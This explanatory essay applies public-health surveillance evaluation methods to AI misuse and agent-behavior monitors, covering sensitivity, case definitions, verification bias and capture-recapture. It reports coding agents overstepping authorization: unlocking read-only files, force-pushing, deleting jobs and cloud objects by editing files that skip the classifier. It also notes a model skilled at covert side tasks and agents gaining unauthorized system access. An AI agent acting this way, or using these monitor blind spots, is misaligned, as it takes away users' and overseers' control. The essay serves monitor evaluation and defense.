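# Evaluating AI misuse and misbehavior monitors with the attributes used for disease surveillance

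## How disease surveillance is evaluated, and what AI monitors do

Public health surveillance is the ongoing collection and analysis of data about health events in order to act on them. Health departments run surveillance systems for infections such as measles and hepatitis, and for injuries, lead poisoning and risky behavior. Since 1988 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published guidance on how to judge whether such a system works. The core of the guidance is a list of attributes, such as the share of cases a system detects and how quickly reports arrive, with suggestions for measuring each.

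AI companies now run monitors that do a similar job. An AI monitor is an automated system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks suspected misuse or misbehavior. Some monitors look for people who want help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Others look for AI agents that go beyond what their users authorized. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. There is no agreed method for evaluating these monitors, and each developer picks its own test cases and reports its own figures. The CDC attributes are a reasonable place to start because public health officials wrote them for systems that differ widely in purpose and design.

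### Cases and outbreaks

A disease report in the United States usually starts with a doctor or laboratory and goes to the county or state health department, then to the CDC, and somebody acts on it along the way. For example, *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) describes how, in some states, a public health nurse promptly investigates every reported case of hepatitis A and refers the patient's contacts for preventive treatment. Officials also add up the same records over months or years to measure the burden of a disease, plan programs and check whether a policy has worked. A health department can wait for reports to come in (passive surveillance) or ask for them (active surveillance). In Vermont, for instance, a department employee telephoned a sample of medical practices every week to ask about selected diseases.

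The nurse's visit is a response to a single case, but detecting an outbreak usually requires looking at many. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004) defines outbreak detection as identifying an increase in the frequency of a disease above its background level. For a few diseases, one case is enough to start an investigation. Acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness, is uncommon and serious, so health workers treat each instance as suspected polio. Most illnesses have no such distinctive sign. The early symptoms of the diseases that a terrorist might spread are common and nonspecific, so health departments that worry about such an attack watch totals of emergency room complaints, medicine sales and school absences. Epidemiologists call this syndromic surveillance. A jump in cough medicine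 purchases across a city might be meaningful even though a single purchase is not, but health officials still have to look further and judge whether the change warrants public health attention.

A system can be good at finding cases and poor at finding outbreaks, so *Guidelines for Evaluating Surveillance Systems* (Klaucke, Buehler and colleagues, 1988) assesses detection on two levels: the share of cases a system finds, and whether it finds epidemics. German and colleagues report that after laboratories in Minnesota began to distinguish subtypes of the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, the surveillance system detected outbreaks that would otherwise have gone unrecognized. The 1988 guidelines also consider false alarms on both levels. A mistaken case report wastes a nurse's time, while a mistaken epidemic can set off a costly investigation and alarm a community.

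### The CDC guidance from 1988 to 2004

The 1988 guidelines list seven attributes: simplicity, flexibility, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value positive, representativeness and timeliness. An evaluator first describes the importance of the disease and how the system works, then lists the actions people have taken because of the system's data, assesses the seven attributes, adds up the direct costs and draws conclusions. Klaucke and colleagues set no pass marks because surveillance systems have different objectives, and an attribute that matters a lot for one may matter little for another. They also reasoned that improving one attribute often worsens another. They cite a trial in which sensitivity rose but timeliness did not improve when health departments actively solicited reports.

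By 2001 health data had begun to move electronically and officials were paying more attention to emerging diseases. German and colleagues revised the guidelines and raised the number of attributes to nine. One addition, data quality, had been a subtopic of representativeness in 1988. The other was stability, which covers such plain matters as how often the computer is down. They also reorganized the evaluation into six tasks, lettered A to F:

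- **A. Engage the stakeholders**, meaning the people who supply the data, use it or live in the affected communities.
- **B. Describe the system**: why the health event matters, what the system is for, how data flow through it, and what it costs to operate. The description includes the case definition, the written criteria by which an event counts as a true instance.
- **C. Focus the evaluation design**: who will use the findings, which questions the evaluation will answer, and what level of performance would count as success.
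- **D. Gather credible evidence** on the system's usefulness and on each of the nine attributes.
- **E. Justify and state conclusions, and make recommendations**, which may include shutting the system down.
- **F. Ensure use of the findings** and share the lessons learned.

The attributes are only part of one task. Task C is easy to overlook but probably matters most for a company that evaluates its own product, because it requires the evaluator to set a standard of success before collecting evidence.

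The 2004 framework is a supplement with a narrower purpose. Fear of terrorism and the growth of electronic records had led health departments to build many costly new outbreak-detection systems before anyone had shown that they were useful. Buehler and colleagues concentrate on timeliness, which they measure along a timeline from exposure to the start of a public health intervention, and on validity, or how well a system's signals correspond to real outbreaks. Under validity they add predictive value negative, the probability that there is no outbreak when there is no signal. They argue that if terrorist attacks are extremely rare, almost every signal will be a false alarm and the system will mainly provide reassurance. That reassurance is worth something only if the system has been shown to detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials are ruling out.

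The supplement also adds portability as an attribute and defines cost more broadly than the earlier guidelines, which counted staff time, telephone bills and other direct expenses. Buehler and colleagues include the expense of investigating false alarms and the harm from outbreaks that a system misses or detects late, and they count these costs from the standpoint of the whole community.

| Attribute | Definition | Introduced |
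|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How plain the system's structure is and how easy it is to operate | 1988 |
| Flexibility | How readily the system adapts to new needs or conditions with little extra time, staff or money | 1988 |
| Acceptability | The willingness of people and organizations to take part in the system | 1988 |
| Sensitivity | The share of all true cases (or outbreaks) that the system detects | 1988 |
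| Predictive value positive (PVP) | The share of flags that are true cases (or outbreaks) | 1988 |
| Representativeness | How accurately the recorded cases reflect the distribution of all cases over time, place and person | 1988 |
| Timeliness | The time between defined steps, from the start of an event to the action taken on it | 1988 |
| Data quality | The completeness and validity of the recorded data | 2001 |
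| Stability | The reliability and availability of the system over time | 2001 |
| Predictive value negative (PVN) | The probability that nothing is wrong when there is no flag | 2004 |
| Portability | How well another organization or place could duplicate the system | 2004 |
| Cost | The expense of running the system, answering its false alarms and missing real events | 2004 in this wide sense |
| Usefulness | The contribution of the system to preventing or controlling harm | 1988, assessed alongside the attributes |

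### What AI monitors do

AI companies run several kinds of monitor at once, and outside organizations keep public records of AI incidents. These monitors and records differ in the data they use, who responds, and whether the response comes in time to stop the event.

| Type | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Users' messages and the model's responses | A block, a pause or a switch to a more cautious or weaker model | The company's software, automatically | Before the full response reaches the user |
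| Agent-behavior monitor that gates actions | The user's messages and the agent's proposed action | Permission or denial | The agent, which has to find another way; a person after repeated denials | Before the action |
| Agent-behavior monitor that runs alongside | The agent's reasoning and actions, and the conversation | An alert, or a paused or ended session | Software first, then the user, a customer's security team or the developer's staff | During or after the action |
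| Account-level review | One account's activity over many conversations | A list of suspicious accounts | Automated reviewers and company staff | After the event |
| Public incident database | News articles | A summary and a label | Outside readers, such as researchers and officials | After the event |

A misuse classifier looks for harmful use by people. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-6 Astra has two tiers, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about where the response falls in a taxonomy of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. Medical screening works similarly, with a cheap test for everyone and an expensive confirmatory test for those who screen positive. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations,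 the numerical states of the network as it writes. If these classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the model stops writing partway through while a separate check determines whether it can continue.

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its Claude models. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier raises a flag, Anthropic can add cautionary instructions to the model's prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response entirely. With Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model with strong hacking ability, Anthropic instead passed flagged requests to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch, though the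 same question later got a normal response.

An agent-behavior monitor looks for unauthorized or harmful actions by an AI agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in unusual detail. In auto mode, a classifier stands in for the user who would otherwise approve each step taken by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Harmless operations, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the classifier. For everything else, the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results of earlier commands because they can contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage allows or blocks the action, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first stage blocked.

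In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block the command because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible. The agent then receives the denial with a reason and looks for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. If nobody is available, the process ends.

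OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra reads more and intervenes later. It examines the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and its actions, and it runs while the agent works, so the agent does not wait for a result. When the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user then reviews what happened and decides whether to resume. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that mistaken flags could slow or stop long-running tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A parallel system inside OpenAI pages employees, who can stop the workload.

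Account-level review deals with harm that no single exchange reveals. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a user who combines individually permissible steps across several sessions or accounts to cause harm. Accounts that cross a risk threshold get deeper automated review and sometimes human review, which can lead to outcomes ranging from extra monitoring to a ban. When Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, it used layered summaries for account-level review. Software summarizes each interaction, then summarizes those summaries, and flags users whose overall pattern looks harmful. Those users are reviewed, and Anthropic takes enforcement action if the review confirms a violation.

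Anthropic also groups conversations into broad topics and compares spikes in account activity with typical use. This is the closest AI companies come to outbreak detection, because both look for departures from a background level. Most performance figures that developers publish are for single messages or actions, which correspond to individual cases of disease.

Organizations outside the AI companies maintain public incident databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that turns news coverage into short AI-written entries. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfigured test environment at a third party. OECD's entry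 on these incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), classes the harm as realized. Another entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), concerns a product launch but appears under the same heading of "incident or hazard". A count of entries therefore mixes harms with warnings and varies with press attention.

### The two-by-two table

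Every monitor that flags some events and passes over others produces four kinds of result. The CDC guidelines label them A to D.

| | True case | Not a case |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | A | B |
| **Not flagged** | C | D |

A is the number of real cases that the monitor caught and C the number it missed. B counts the false alarms. D, usually by far the largest number, counts the harmless events that the monitor rightly left alone. The basic rates are all fractions of these four numbers:

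| Rate | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A/(A+C) | Of all true cases, how many did the monitor flag? |
| False negative rate | C/(A+C) | Of all true cases, how many did it miss? |
| False positive rate | B/(B+D) | Of all harmless events, how many did it flag? |
| Predictive value positive | A/(A+B) | Of all flags, how many were true cases? |
| Predictive value negative | D/(C+D) | Of all unflagged events, how many were harmless? |
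| Base rate | (A+C)/(A+B+C+D) | Of all events, how many were true cases? |

Machine learning researchers use the same formulas but call sensitivity "recall" and predictive value positive "precision". For outbreak detection, the terms in these formulas are counts of outbreaks and quiet periods instead of individual cases.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. Both start with the number of harmless events flagged (B), but the first divides it by all harmless events and the second by all flags. When harmless events vastly outnumber true cases, a monitor can have a very low false positive rate even though most of its flags are wrong.

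An evaluation rarely fills all four cells, and which ones it fills depends on which records the evaluator starts with. Klaucke and colleagues describe a review of hospital charts for 1,604 patients admitted with a stroke-related diagnosis. The reviewers confirmed 903 strokes, so A was 903, B was 701 and the predictive value positive was 56%. Because they started with the flagged patients, they did not see the charts of patients whose strokes doctors had failed to recognize. C was therefore unknown, and the reviewers could not calculate sensitivity.

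Anthropic ran auto mode's classifier on 10,000 commands from its employees' ordinary work and found a false positive rate of 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the false negative rate was 17%. Each rate describes one column of the table. Because Anthropic collected the two sets separately, the ratio of 52 to 10,000 doesn't show how common such actions are, and these figures aren't enough to calculate what share of the classifier's blocks are justified.

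The bottom row is the hardest to check because nobody had a reason to examine the events in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that internal monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-horizon deception. That finding concerns what the monitor flagged, so how reassuring it is depends on C, the number of such events that went unflagged. There is some reason for caution, because the same document reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

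## What counts as a case, and how good the records are

All four cells of the two-by-two table depend on which events count as true cases. Epidemiologists set this out in a case definition. According to German and colleagues, it can combine symptoms, laboratory results, behavior and facts about person, place and time. It can also have grades of certainty, usually suspected, probable and confirmed.

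An evaluator needs a case definition to calculate sensitivity or predictive value. Assessing timeliness and representativeness also requires one, because timeliness depends on when a case begins and representativeness on which cases go unrecorded. Two evaluators with different definitions can get very different results for the same system, even if both calculate correctly.

### Hubei's count in February 2020

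At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, China's Hubei province counted only patients with a positive laboratory test. On February 12, 2020, it began to include "clinically diagnosed" patients. The Straits Times' *Sudden surge* (2020) gives the new criteria as symptoms of severe respiratory disease and lung lesions on a CT scan. Hubei reported 1,638 new cases for February 11 and 14,840 for February 12.

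The World Health Organization (WHO) noted in its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) that 13,332 of the 14,840 new cases were clinically diagnosed. The other 1,508 had a positive test, as the old definition required. That was fewer than the day before, even though the total daily count rose ninefold.

At first, WHO reported only laboratory-confirmed cases and asked China when in the outbreak the additional patients had fallen ill. Its next report listed laboratory-confirmed, clinically diagnosed and suspected cases in separate columns, so readers could follow each count over time.

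Hubei had a good reason for the change. Laboratories could not test everyone, and officials wanted patients with signs of pneumonia to get standard treatment sooner, according to China Services Info. The province used the clinical definition for only one week, according to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*. A broad definition is useful for deciding whom to treat, but keeping the definition the same matters more for tracking an epidemic.

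The definition also affected how deadly the disease appeared. *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases* reports that in Wuhan, Hubei's capital, 5.2% of 29,886 confirmed patients died, against 1.2% of 21,960 clinically diagnosed patients. Pooling the two groups gives about 3.5%. The definition affected the trend much less. The average number of people each patient infected fell below one on February 6 among confirmed cases and on February 8 among clinically diagnosed ones.

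China issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition, according to *Scientific research*, a page from the University of Hong Kong's public health school. The page also summarizes an estimate from *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) that China would have had more than 230,000 confirmed cases in the first wave if the fifth version had applied throughout and there had been enough tests.

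### When an agent's action is a case

The difficult part of defining a case for AI agents is deciding whether the user authorized the action. Anthropic calls an action "overeager" when the agent is trying to help but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition with two conditions. The action must fall outside what the user's prompt explicitly or implicitly authorizes, and it must either change something, such as a file, or read from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder that holds login keys. A log of the agent's commands shows what it changed or read, but someone has to read the conversation to find out whether the user authorized it.

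The same command can therefore be a case in one session and not in another. A force-push overwrites the history of a shared code repository. An agent that force-pushes is following instructions if the user typed "force-push this branch," but Anthropic counts the force-push as overeager if the user typed "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), because the user never mentioned a force-push.

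One written rule can change both how often agents bypass a protection and how clearly a bypass counts as a case. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with another AI model playing the user. The agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. In 87% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, the agent unlocked the file or found another way to write the content. Whether these were cases is debatable, since an agent could reasonably take the error for a broken setting. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing or unlocking read-only files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, still did so in 13 of 100 sessions, which are much harder to excuse.

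Three kinds of example test a definition especially well:

- **A vague instruction.** A user said "cancel my job," and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Under Anthropic's rule, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The deletion is then a case even if the agent guessed correctly. A definition based on outcomes would excuse the lucky guess.
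- **An earlier approval.** A user approves one deletion, and the agent later makes a similar one without asking. Anthropic's position is that one approval does not establish a pattern. Its own classifier has trouble here: in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted something that merely looked like consent. A written definition could limit each approval to the same kind of action on the same target.
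- **A dual-use question.** A student and a would-be attacker may ask how a virus evades the immune system in exactly the same words. A definition based on content has to count both questions or neither. One based on intent would separate them, but the message alone does not reveal intent.

Public health sometimes tracks things that no laboratory can test for. In *Evaluating Behavioral Health Surveillance Systems*, Azofeifa, Stroup and colleagues (2018) extend the idea of a case to behaviors and thoughts, including thoughts of suicide, and acknowledge that there may be no gold standard to check them against. Grading cases by certainty lets an evaluator record a doubtful event without treating it as proven. Lim and Neo do something similar by having their model graders mark some positive verdicts as a "tough call."

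The table shows Hubei's grades, as *Predictive Model and Risk Factors for Case Fatality of COVID-19* describes them, next to one possible set of grades for overeager actions.

| Grade | COVID-19 in Hubei | Overeager agent action |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Symptoms and a history of exposure | A monitor flagged an action that changed something |
| Probable | The same, plus signs of disease on a lung scan ("clinically diagnosed") | A reviewer read the conversation and found no instruction that covers the action |
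| Confirmed | A positive laboratory test | The user denies having authorized it, or a written rule prohibited it |

A user's statement that an action was unauthorized is the closest equivalent to a laboratory test for confirming a case, though users may forgive an unauthorized action that turned out well. Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions mixes grades of evidence, including actions that an employee refused to allow at the time and others that somebody flagged afterward.

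Test prompts that state exactly what the agent may do make it easier to label when the agent oversteps, but Qu and colleagues found that they also change the agent's behavior. Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of 76 scenarios when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, and in 17.1% when the researchers deleted that passage. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger test that also varied other features of the scenarios. Such prompts may still make an agent look more careful than it is with ordinary, vague requests.

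### The unit of counting

A definition also has to specify what is being counted, which for AI monitors could be a message, a tool call (one command by an agent), a session, an account or a coordinated campaign across several accounts.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 accounts that in one week start 10,000 sessions, send 100,000 messages and trigger 500,000 tool calls. Sixty of the tool calls are harmful, and they result from 30 messages in 12 sessions on six accounts. One group controls four of those six accounts, and each of the other 996 accounts belongs to a different person.

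| Unit | Total | True cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 500,000 | 60 | 0.012% |
| Message | 100,000 | 30 | 0.03% |
| Session | 10,000 | 12 | 0.12% |
| Account | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Person or coordinated group | 997 | 3 | 0.3% |

The base rate is 50 times higher for accounts than for tool calls, although the traffic is identical. It falls again in the last row because four accounts become one case. In practice, a company rarely knows who controls which accounts, so it can only estimate that row. The monitor's apparent performance also depends on what counts as a case. If it flags one harmful tool call in each of the 12 sessions, its sensitivity is 20% for tool calls and 100% for sessions.

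OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. People can easily misquote either number as the overall rate if they don't say whether it counts users or messages.

The best unit to count is usually the one somebody will act on, such as tool calls for a monitor that blocks commands or accounts for a team that bans users. Some harms, like those that account-level review looks for, do not exist at smaller units. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages, so a reviewer who labels messages one by one may find nothing wrong with any of them.

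### How far reviewers and graders agree

Even with a written definition and a fixed unit, people can label the same event differently. The simplest measure is the percentage of events on which two reviewers agree, but this is misleading when cases are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 1% of events at random will agree about 98% of the time, because both call nearly everything harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

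κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from how often each reviewer uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

AI developers often use a model as the grader because it can read far more transcripts than people can. Lim and Neo checked three of their model graders against a person who could not see the graders' verdicts, using ten transcripts per grader. Two graders matched the person on every transcript the person could decide, for a kappa of 1.00. That is encouraging, but ten transcripts are very few, and a grader that agreed with the person 80% of the time would match on all ten about once in nine tries.

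The remaining grader looked for agents that edited files when the user had only asked questions. It agreed with the person on seven of ten transcripts. Chance agreement was about 46%, so kappa was (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 0.44. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person considered too minor to count. The written criteria had no such exception, so Lim and Neo sided with the grader. With the sample weighted to represent all the sessions, the person accepted only 55% of the grader's positive labels, so an exception for trivial edits would remove nearly half the cases.

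Qu and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a model grader to label runs as overeager, then had 50 runs relabeled by hand. The rules and the hand labels agreed with a kappa of 0.73. The rules missed no overeager runs in the sample, but 24% of the runs they flagged were not overeager. All of these errors came from one of the 24 scenario types, where a rule fired on an empty record. This was a software bug, so rewriting the definition would not fix it. Kappa alone does not show whether disagreements come from a bug or an unclear definition, so somebody has to read them.

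Both kappas could be different in ordinary use. Kappa depends on the mix of cases, and Lim and Neo deliberately picked more positive and borderline transcripts than a random sample would contain.

### Completeness and validity

Data quality is a separate attribute because a correct label is of limited use if the rest of the record is missing or wrong. German and colleagues suggest an easy way to check completeness, which is to calculate the percentage of fields that are blank or marked "unknown." To check validity, an evaluator compares a sample of the records with a better source, such as patients' charts or interviews.

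Some gaps in AI records are deliberate. Anthropic hides the results of earlier commands from its classifier for Claude Code, so the classifier cannot determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up. A human reviewer needs the fuller record to label the case, so a company should store more than its monitor reads.

Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation, provide an example of records that are both incomplete and invalid. NCMEC counted 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had scanned material intended for training its models. These reports contained no information about offenders or victims that police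 could act on. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 to expect such reports, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 images and videos it had reported and found that 99.6% were false positives. It retracted all but 4,376 reports. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which is sensible for cleaning training data because losing a harmless picture matters little. But it sent the same flags to NCMEC as reports of suspected crimes.

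The reporting form added to the confusion because it had a single checkbox for "Generative AI," as Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn explains in her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for users' requests for such images, and for real photographs in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025, and said that none involved AI-generated material. In the meantime, the *New York Times* had reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the misunderstanding lasted about six months. NCMEC's annual report gives a narrower count of more than 182,000 reports in 2025 about offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

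NCMEC uses a measure of completeness that AI companies could copy for their own flags. It classes a report as a "referral" if it has enough detail for police to act, and as "informational" if it does not or if the image is already widely reported. More than half of the reports from Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI had too little information to determine where the offense took place, so NCMEC could not send them to a particular police force. By early 2026, NCMEC was seeing significant improvements from Amazon AI Services and xAI.

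## Sensitivity: how much is caught, and how to estimate what is missed

Sensitivity is A/(A+C), but evaluators often can't calculate it because C is the number of true cases that nobody noticed. The miss rate, or false negative rate, also depends on C. German and colleagues note that measuring sensitivity usually requires data from outside the surveillance system, such as medical records or disease registries. AI companies have few comparable outside records, so they mostly have to estimate C.

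### The classifier and the whole system

A health department learns of a case only if the patient feels ill enough to see a doctor, the doctor recognizes the disease, and somebody sends in a report. Missing cases at any step lowers the sensitivity of the whole system, however good the laboratory test is. For example, only about one in five dengue cases causes symptoms, according to *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases*. Even if every patient with symptoms saw a doctor and every doctor reported the case, a health department would learn of only about 20% of cases from these reports.

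An AI monitor can miss cases because its classifier never sees them. In Claude Code's auto mode, file edits within the project skip the classifier because people can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that unauthorized changes can escape the classifier this way. In one group of tests, the agent had to delete old objects from cloud storage. When it could not find the usual command, it often edited a project file that listed the objects, which had the same effect in the test environment but skipped the classifier.

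Across all their tests, the agent attempted 142 actions that affected something outside the user's authorization. The classifier read 91 of them and blocked 27:

sensitivity of the system = share of cases read × sensitivity on those cases = 91/142 × 27/91 = 64% × 30% = 19%

A developer could correctly report either 30% or 19%. The 30% is useful to engineers improving the classifier, while the 19% matters to a user whose files are at risk. Even a perfect classifier would raise the system's sensitivity only to 64% unless it also read the file edits.

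### Verification bias

In most monitoring systems, reviewers look only at what the monitor flagged, so they find many of the false alarms but almost none of the misses. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. It also occurs in medicine when doctors give the definitive test only to patients who screened positive.

Suppose a monitor flags 500 sessions in a month and reviewers confirm 300 as true cases. Users complain about another ten cases that the monitor missed. Dividing 300 by 310 gives a sensitivity of 97%. But if the monitor also missed 290 cases that nobody complained about, the company's records would look the same and the true sensitivity would be 300/600, or 50%.

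Verification bias can also distort a comparison between two systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in auto mode with sessions in which users approved commands themselves. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual ones. Anthropic drew both groups from sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, so neither percentage includes harm that the pipeline missed. The percentages are also comparable only if the pipeline flags both kinds of session equally readily. If it flagged more auto mode sessions for trivial reasons, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if the amount of harm were the same.

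### Sampling the unflagged events

The most direct way to estimate how many cases the monitor missed is to review a random sample of the events it did not flag. But true cases are usually so rare that even a large sample may contain none.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 sessions. Its monitor flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm 400 as true cases. The reviewers also read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions from the 998,000 that the monitor did not flag, and find no true cases. There could still be hundreds of missed cases among the unflagged sessions. If a share *p* of unflagged sessions are true cases, the chance that a sample of *n* sessions contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the approximate upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

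With 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Applied to 998,000 sessions, it allows about 1,000 misses. The monitor's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 400/1,400, or 29%. Showing that it is higher takes a much larger sample:

| Sensitivity to be shown | Most misses allowed | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 29% | 998 | 3,000 |
| At least 50% | 400 | about 7,500 |
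| At least 80% | 100 | about 30,000 |
| At least 90% | 44 | about 67,000 |

If the reviewers had found one true case among the 3,000 sessions, the best estimate would be 333 missed cases and a sensitivity of 55%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 18% to 98%, so the estimate would still be very imprecise.

Few companies will pay people to read 30,000 harmless sessions, but a model can do most of the reading. Errors by this grader can greatly change the estimate of missed cases. If it recognizes only half of the true cases, a sample in which it finds none could be hiding twice as many misses as it would with a perfect grader. If it wrongly labels one harmless session in 1,000, it would produce about three false cases in the sample, which would imply about 1,000 misses that never happened. People should at least confirm whatever the grader finds.

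Evaluators can also sample more heavily where misses are likely. In auto mode, for example, the classifier's second stage clears most of what the first stage flags. Anthropic reports that it reduced the share of ordinary commands flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. The first stage missed 6.6% of real overeager actions, and the two stages together missed 17%, so the second stage wrongly cleared about 60% of the missed actions. The commands it clears make up only about 8% of ordinary traffic, and a random sample of them should turn up misses much faster than a random sample of all traffic.

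In the example of a million sessions, suppose 80,000 unflagged sessions were of this kind. A sample of 3,000 from that group with no misses would put an upper limit of about 80 on the misses in the group. The evaluator would still have to sample the other 918,000 unflagged sessions and add the two estimates together. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the larger group.

### Capture-recapture

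German and colleagues also mention capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. It needs two sources that detect cases separately and a way to tell which cases appear in both.

Suppose one source finds 60 cases, another finds 40, and 24 appear in both. The second source found 24 of the first source's 60 cases, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding the cases that the first source missed, its 40 cases are 40% of the total, so there are about 100 cases in all:

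total cases ≈ (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

Together, the sources found 76 different cases (60 + 40 − 24), so about 24 of the estimated 100 escaped both. The first source has a sensitivity of about 60%, the second about 40%, and the combination about 76%. These estimates come from comparing the two lists, and nobody had to read any unflagged sessions.

The calculation underestimates the total if neither source can detect some of the cases. Suppose there were another 100 cases in a language that neither source can read. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 100 cases when the true total is 200. The first source would appear to have a sensitivity of 60%, when the real figure is 30%.

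An Anthropic experiment makes it possible to test the method where the true total is known. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

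| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An evaluator who knew only about the commands that the testers or auto mode caught would not know about the 110 in the table that both missed. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of (143 × 937) / 137, or about 978 commands, with only 35 missed by both. Auto mode's sensitivity would appear to be 96%, when it was actually 89%. Some dangerous commands are probably easier for everyone to recognize, so the testers and auto mode tended to catch the same ones.

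The error here is modest, perhaps because a person and a classifier work differently. It could be much larger for two classifiers that share a base model or training data, which is the most convenient pair for a company to compare. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and one that reads only its actions would be a better pair. Anthropic expects each to catch some things the other cannot.

Sources can also overlap too little. If a monitor blocks an action, the user never suffers the harm and has no reason to report it. User reports will then consist almost entirely of cases that the monitor missed, and capture-recapture will greatly overestimate the total. A company can avoid this problem by temporarily running the monitor so that it records its decisions without blocking anything, provided the actions are harmless enough to allow.

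### Planted test cases

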